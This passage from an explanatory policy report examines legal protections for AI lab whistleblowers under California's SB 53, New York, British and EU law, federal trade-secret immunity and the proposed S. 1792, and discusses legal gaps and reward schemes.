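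The engineer may first want to know whether her concern is sound. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts insiders in touch with independent experts and helps them frame a question without revealing confidential information. She could ask, for example, how dangerous it generally is to release a model before completing a certain kind of biosecurity test. If the expert thinks the risk is low, she has avoided an unnecessary conflict. But an expert who doesn't know which model she means may miss the detail that makes the case serious.

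Finding a lawyer can be difficult. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide for people in conflict with a lab, claims that several large law firms refused to help because an executive had already consulted them. A firm that has received confidential information from one side usually can't represent the other, so a company could consult good lawyers to stop an opponent from hiring them. Nobody has verified the claim, and the guide names neither the lab nor the firms. Large firms also have many technology companies as clients, so some would refuse even if no company had tried to block them. Either way, the guide sensibly advises trying smaller firms and getting written confirmation that they have no conflict of interest.

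The same author co-founded More Light, a nonprofit that aims to connect insiders with lawyers, security specialists and therapists. Its guide rightly warns against isolation, since people under this kind of pressure need friends as well as experts. Some of its other advice is risky. The author gave friends an encrypted archive and gave other people the password, so that the information would survive if something happened. An insider who did this with company files could give her employer a valid reason to dismiss her, so she should ask a lawyer before copying anything.

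Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, offers insiders a safer way to avoid acting alone. An insider can leave information in its encrypted digital safe and decide later what to do with it. With her permission, Psst's lawyers can look for other people who have left similar concerns. Two colleagues who are each waiting for the other to speak, as in the earlier example, can find that out without first confiding in someone at work.

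## What the law protects, and what it leaves out

Whether the law protects an insider depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she wants to tell. Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for a lab that released a model before a biosecurity test had finished. She has a confidential test log suggesting that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. No law required the lab to finish the test, and the lab had never publicly promised to do so. She is thinking of telling her manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist.

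American law fits her case badly because legislators wrote most of it for people who report crimes and fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act might help her if she worked for a listed company that had misled its investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about danger, but only from government employees. For now, she has to rely mainly on her state's law.

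### California's general law

Devin Kim's suit against xAI relies on Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a manager or a government agency. The section doesn't protect an engineer who raises a concern, even with her own manager, if she doesn't think the lab broke any law.

Section 1102.5 exempts employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a lab could argue that it dismissed her for passing on the confidential log rather than for complaining. The exemption matters less if she shows the log to a manager who is already allowed to see it.

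Her lawyer would therefore look for a law the lab might have broken, as Kim's lawyers did. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has made this easier since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make materially false statements about those risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, notes that section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties.

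If the lab had promised in its framework to finish biosecurity tests before every release, the engineer could have told the state's attorney general that the lab was breaking the law. Her protection may therefore depend on one sentence in a company document, which gives companies a reason to keep such documents vague.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a law. According to FindLaw's text of the section, it applies when a "covered employee" has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or another covered employee who can investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent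 the disclosure. Unlike section 1102.5, the new section has no exemption for trade secrets.

The definitions in FindLaw's copy of section 1107 narrow this protection considerably. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The list covers the engineer's fear about a virus, but it would not cover a fear that criminals would direct the model to attack hospital computers, however many patients might die.

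Suppose one model has a 2% chance of helping a terrorist kill 1,000 people in one attack, and another is certain to cause 40 serious injuries a year in separate accidents. The second would harm more people on average, 40 compared with 20, but only the first could count as a catastrophic risk, and a court would still have to decide whether 2% is "material". LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough.

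The engineer must also be a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She almost certainly qualifies if she runs biosecurity tests, but she may not if she works on another team and saw the log by chance. LawAI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that the courts may have to decide. In that case, she would learn whether she was covered only after the lab had retaliated and she had sued.

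Amendments removed contractors from the act's whistleblower provisions and cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reported that late changes had weakened safeguards. Labs often hire contractors to test models, so the amendments removed protection from some of the people most likely to discover a dangerous capability. A contractor who works full-time for one lab could argue that she is really an employee, but she would have to risk reporting before she knew whether a court agreed.

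The act also does not apply to every AI company. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so. Of the two, only OpenAI had annual revenue above $500 million, which makes a developer "large". Other labs have released much stronger models since then, so the count is probably out of date.

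### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A large developer must give covered employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee on the investigation every month, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee accuses the chief executive, the company doesn't have to share her report with him. But the law doesn't expressly forbid anyone from showing him the report, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't bar the company from trying to identify her.

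An employee can use this channel if she reports in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, a higher standard. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished her.

If the engineer has a claim, SB 53 is fairly favourable to her. It applies the same contributing-factor test as section 1102.5. A court can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten her colleagues into silence. The lab can't suspend that order by appealing. If she wins, the court can order the lab to pay her legal fees.

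The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of private lawsuits.

Even if she keeps her job, her report may change nothing. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. The state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 makes retaliation less likely or less harmful, but it does little to raise Δp, the difference that speaking makes in the earlier rule for when a person speaks.

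### New York, Britain and the European Union

New York law gives the engineer more protection. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The conduct doesn't have to be illegal, and the danger can be to one person. She can report it to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress, but she must normally try to alert a supervisor first, though not if the danger is imminent and serious. The law's reach is limited because most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California.

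Britain's Employment Rights Act covers Google DeepMind's London staff and protects workers who report danger even when no one has broken the law. A worker must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting it is in the public interest. Telling her employer is the safest choice. She is also protected if she tells the official regulator responsible for the subject and reasonably believes that her information is substantially true, but Britain has no general regulator for frontier AI. If she tells a journalist, she is protected only under stricter conditions. For example, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances.

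The European Union's Whistleblower Directive mainly protects people who report breaches of EU law. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a dangerous model without adequate tests might well be a breach. The directive also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly breaking them. A dangerous release is therefore less likely to be legal in Europe than in California.

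The directive is also clearer about trade secrets and the press. An insider may disclose a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to reveal the breach. She may go public if the authorities have not acted within the deadline, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the European Commission's AI Office through the encrypted tool it opened in November 2025, but she probably could not rely on a European court to reinstate her if she were fired.

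### Trade-secret immunity

An employer can sue an insider as well as dismiss her. Congress limited the risk of a lawsuit in 2016 with 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which gives people immunity from federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in court papers filed under seal.

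If the engineer suspects that the early release was illegal, this immunity lets her show the log to a lawyer and ask. But if the lawyer tells her that it was legal and she believes him, she no longer has a suspected violation to report, and the immunity probably wouldn't cover a later warning to an official about the danger alone. It never covers disclosures to evaluators or journalists, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a system to obtain documents.

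Section 1833(b) also doesn't protect anyone from dismissal. A covered employee who gave the log to California's attorney general under SB 53 might be protected from dismissal but not clearly from a trade-secret suit. She could argue that the suit was itself retaliation, but no court is known to have decided the point.

The table shows how each law would apply to someone who works in its jurisdiction and believes the danger is real, if no ordinary law forbids the release.

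| | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No | No | No |
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | On the same conditions, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, normally after she has tried to alert a supervisor | No | No |
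| Federal trade-secret immunity | Not needed if he may see the log | No, unless she suspects a breach of law | No | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Only if the release breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | On the same condition | Generally no | On the same condition, as a last resort or in an emergency |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Yes, if the regulator is responsible for the subject | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions |
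| S. 1792 (proposed) | Yes, if the lab failed to respond appropriately | On the same condition; also members of Congress | No | No |

No American law in the table protects the engineer when she tells an evaluator, although evaluators may understand her evidence better than any regulator. She depends instead on the lab's agreement with the evaluator, and OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research give her much less freedom than Anthropic's terms with METR. According to LawAI, SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation either. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California created frameworks that month for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. But certification does not by itself add an evaluator to the people section 1107.1 allows her to tell.

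### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), usually called S. 1792, would protect current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the United States. It would protect them for reporting a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a colleague with the power to act, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. LawAI considered the most important part of the bill to be its protection for people who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

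The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told the Washington Post in 2003 that understaffing was endangering the public. In 2010 a federal appeals court treated her warnings as protected. It considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. By these standards, the engineer's test log is a good basis for a warning, while a general prediction that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may be too vague. S. 1792 would not protect warnings made to a newspaper, as Chambers's were.

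The words about a failure to respond could leave the engineer's first report unprotected. If she tells her manager about the log on Monday morning, the lab could argue that it hasn't yet had time to fail to respond. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends deleting the words because they could make her prove both the danger and the poor response. The bill partly addresses this by requiring only a reasonable belief. Deleting the words would also protect people who report a danger that the company is already handling well, but a confidential report of that kind would do little harm.

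An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures that Congress wrote in 2000 for airline workers. These use the contributing-factor test and let the department order provisional reinstatement after investigating. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

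The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year time limit for claims, but that limit applies to the lawsuit that follows a complaint to the Department of Labor. The airline whistleblower procedures give employees only 90 days to file that complaint, and the bill appears to adopt this deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the earlier deadline and lose her claim.

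An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. In the earlier example, the engineer stayed silent because her expected loss of $180,000 was greater than her expected gain of $150,000. If she had a 50% chance of recovering in court the $600,000 that retaliation would cost her, her expected loss would fall to $90,000 and she would speak. If the full $600,000 counted as lost pay and the court doubled it, a 50% chance of winning $1.2 million would cover her whole loss on average.

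Much of that loss could be in shares, and courts might not count all of them as back pay. She would also have to pay her rent while the case went on.

No contract, including a confidentiality agreement, could waive an employee's rights under the bill or force her into arbitration before she used them. But trade-secret law might still restrict what she could disclose, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and contains no trade-secret immunity of its own. If the danger she reported broke no law, the existing immunity in section 1833(b) might not apply, and the lab could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. Congress could settle this by extending that immunity to everything the bill allows people to report.

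### The bill's course through Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Senator Chris Coons's office (2025) argued that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements were discouraging staff from contacting the federal government, including Congress. Members of the House introduced a matching bill, and 22 organisations later wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

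More than a year later, the bill still had not reached a vote. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so many measures that would stall alone are attached to it. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also said it added protection for contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

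In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, The Legal 500 reported. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill quickly without a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting. The attempt evidently failed, since the bill was still pending on 5 November.

Congress is not known to have enacted either version by the beginning of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill then, and that debate over it had shifted largely to exports of AI chips to China. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill already has sponsors from both parties, so its main problem may be getting floor time.

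### Federal rules that could replace state ones

Other proposals in Congress could change the engineer's position by overriding state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would override state laws on how companies build models, but not state rules on how people use AI or general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues still considered Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

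Obernolte and Trahan split most of the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require frontier developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside verification. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) described these duties but mentioned no whistleblower terms. Trahan's office said the proposal would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Lau and colleagues noted that by late November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

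S. 1792 does not override state law, so an insider could use it alongside SB 53. The effect of the other proposals would depend on their wording. If Congress replaced SB 53's safety duties with federal ones, section 1102.5 would still protect employees who reported a breach, because it also covers violations of federal law. But if Congress also overrode section 1107.1 without enacting an equivalent, the engineer would lose her only protection under California law for reporting a danger that breaks no law. A version that overrode only weaker state laws would be safer for her, though the courts might have to decide whether a state's whistleblower rule was weaker than the federal one.

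### Remaining gaps, and the case for caution

AIWI wants S. 1792 to cover breaches of state law too, since states are regulating AI faster than Congress. It also recommends a ban on agreements that discourage people from reporting, modelled on the SEC rule at issue in the complaint about OpenAI's contracts, and wants courts to be able to issue orders quickly when there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

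AIWI's most contentious proposal is to protect public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. If a regulator ignored an engineer's report, she could then go public with legal protection. But an insider who distrusts the government could regard every official report as futile, so Congress would need to define "futile". The European approach of setting a deadline for responding to reports is clearer.

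Companies also have reason to worry about their secrets. S. 1792 would let an insider give information to any of the 535 members of Congress, and its text doesn't require her to do so confidentially or leave out unnecessary details. A training method could end up in an ordinary office email account, which a foreign intelligence service might find easier to reach than the lab's servers. Congress could reduce the risk by naming one office with secure systems to receive technical evidence, while letting insiders tell any member that a danger exists. The office would need experts who could understand the evidence.

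Some reports will also be wrong, and an employee who expects to lose her job may make a report to gain legal protection. A company can still dismiss her if it has strong evidence that it would have done so anyway, but a manager may keep a poor employee to avoid a lawsuit. These problems do fairly little harm when the report goes privately to a regulator, who can check it and close the case. A false alarm in a newspaper could drive away a company's customers and frighten the public before anyone has checked it. That risk justifies demanding more of people who go public, but it doesn't justify leaving an engineer unprotected when she talks to her own manager.

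### Would rewards help?

Legal protection can at best return what a whistleblower lost, but some American laws also pay her. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million.

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from the fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales mentioned earlier, which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where companies bill the government and whistleblowers can often claim a reward, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The economists found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

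A gap that large suggests that money matters, but the comparison is not an experiment. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, including how many employees see the bills, and it accounted for only a minority of the cases. The study also doesn't cover frauds that nobody discovered.

A reward can outweigh almost everything else for a person deciding whether to speak. If the engineer had evidence of fraud that led to a $100 million recovery, her reward would be at least $15 million. Even a 5% chance of that reward would be worth $750,000 to her, more than four times the $180,000 she expected to lose.

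An insider who has no evidence of fraud, only of a lawful risk her lab took with a model, would get no share of recovered money because there would be none to recover. S. 1792 offers no reward, as The Legal 500 noted. The SEC might reward her if the lab had lied to investors about its safety tests. That would cover some of the worst conduct, but not recklessness by an honest company.

Congress could instead pay insiders a fixed sum when a regulator confirms that they have revealed a serious hidden danger. The regulator would then have to decide whether the danger had been real, perhaps after the lab had fixed it and nothing had happened. This would be harder than investigating fraud, because the regulator would have to estimate the chance of a disaster rather than look for missing money. A large prize could also tempt an engineer to save her discovery for the regulator when telling her manager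 could have got the problem fixed quickly.
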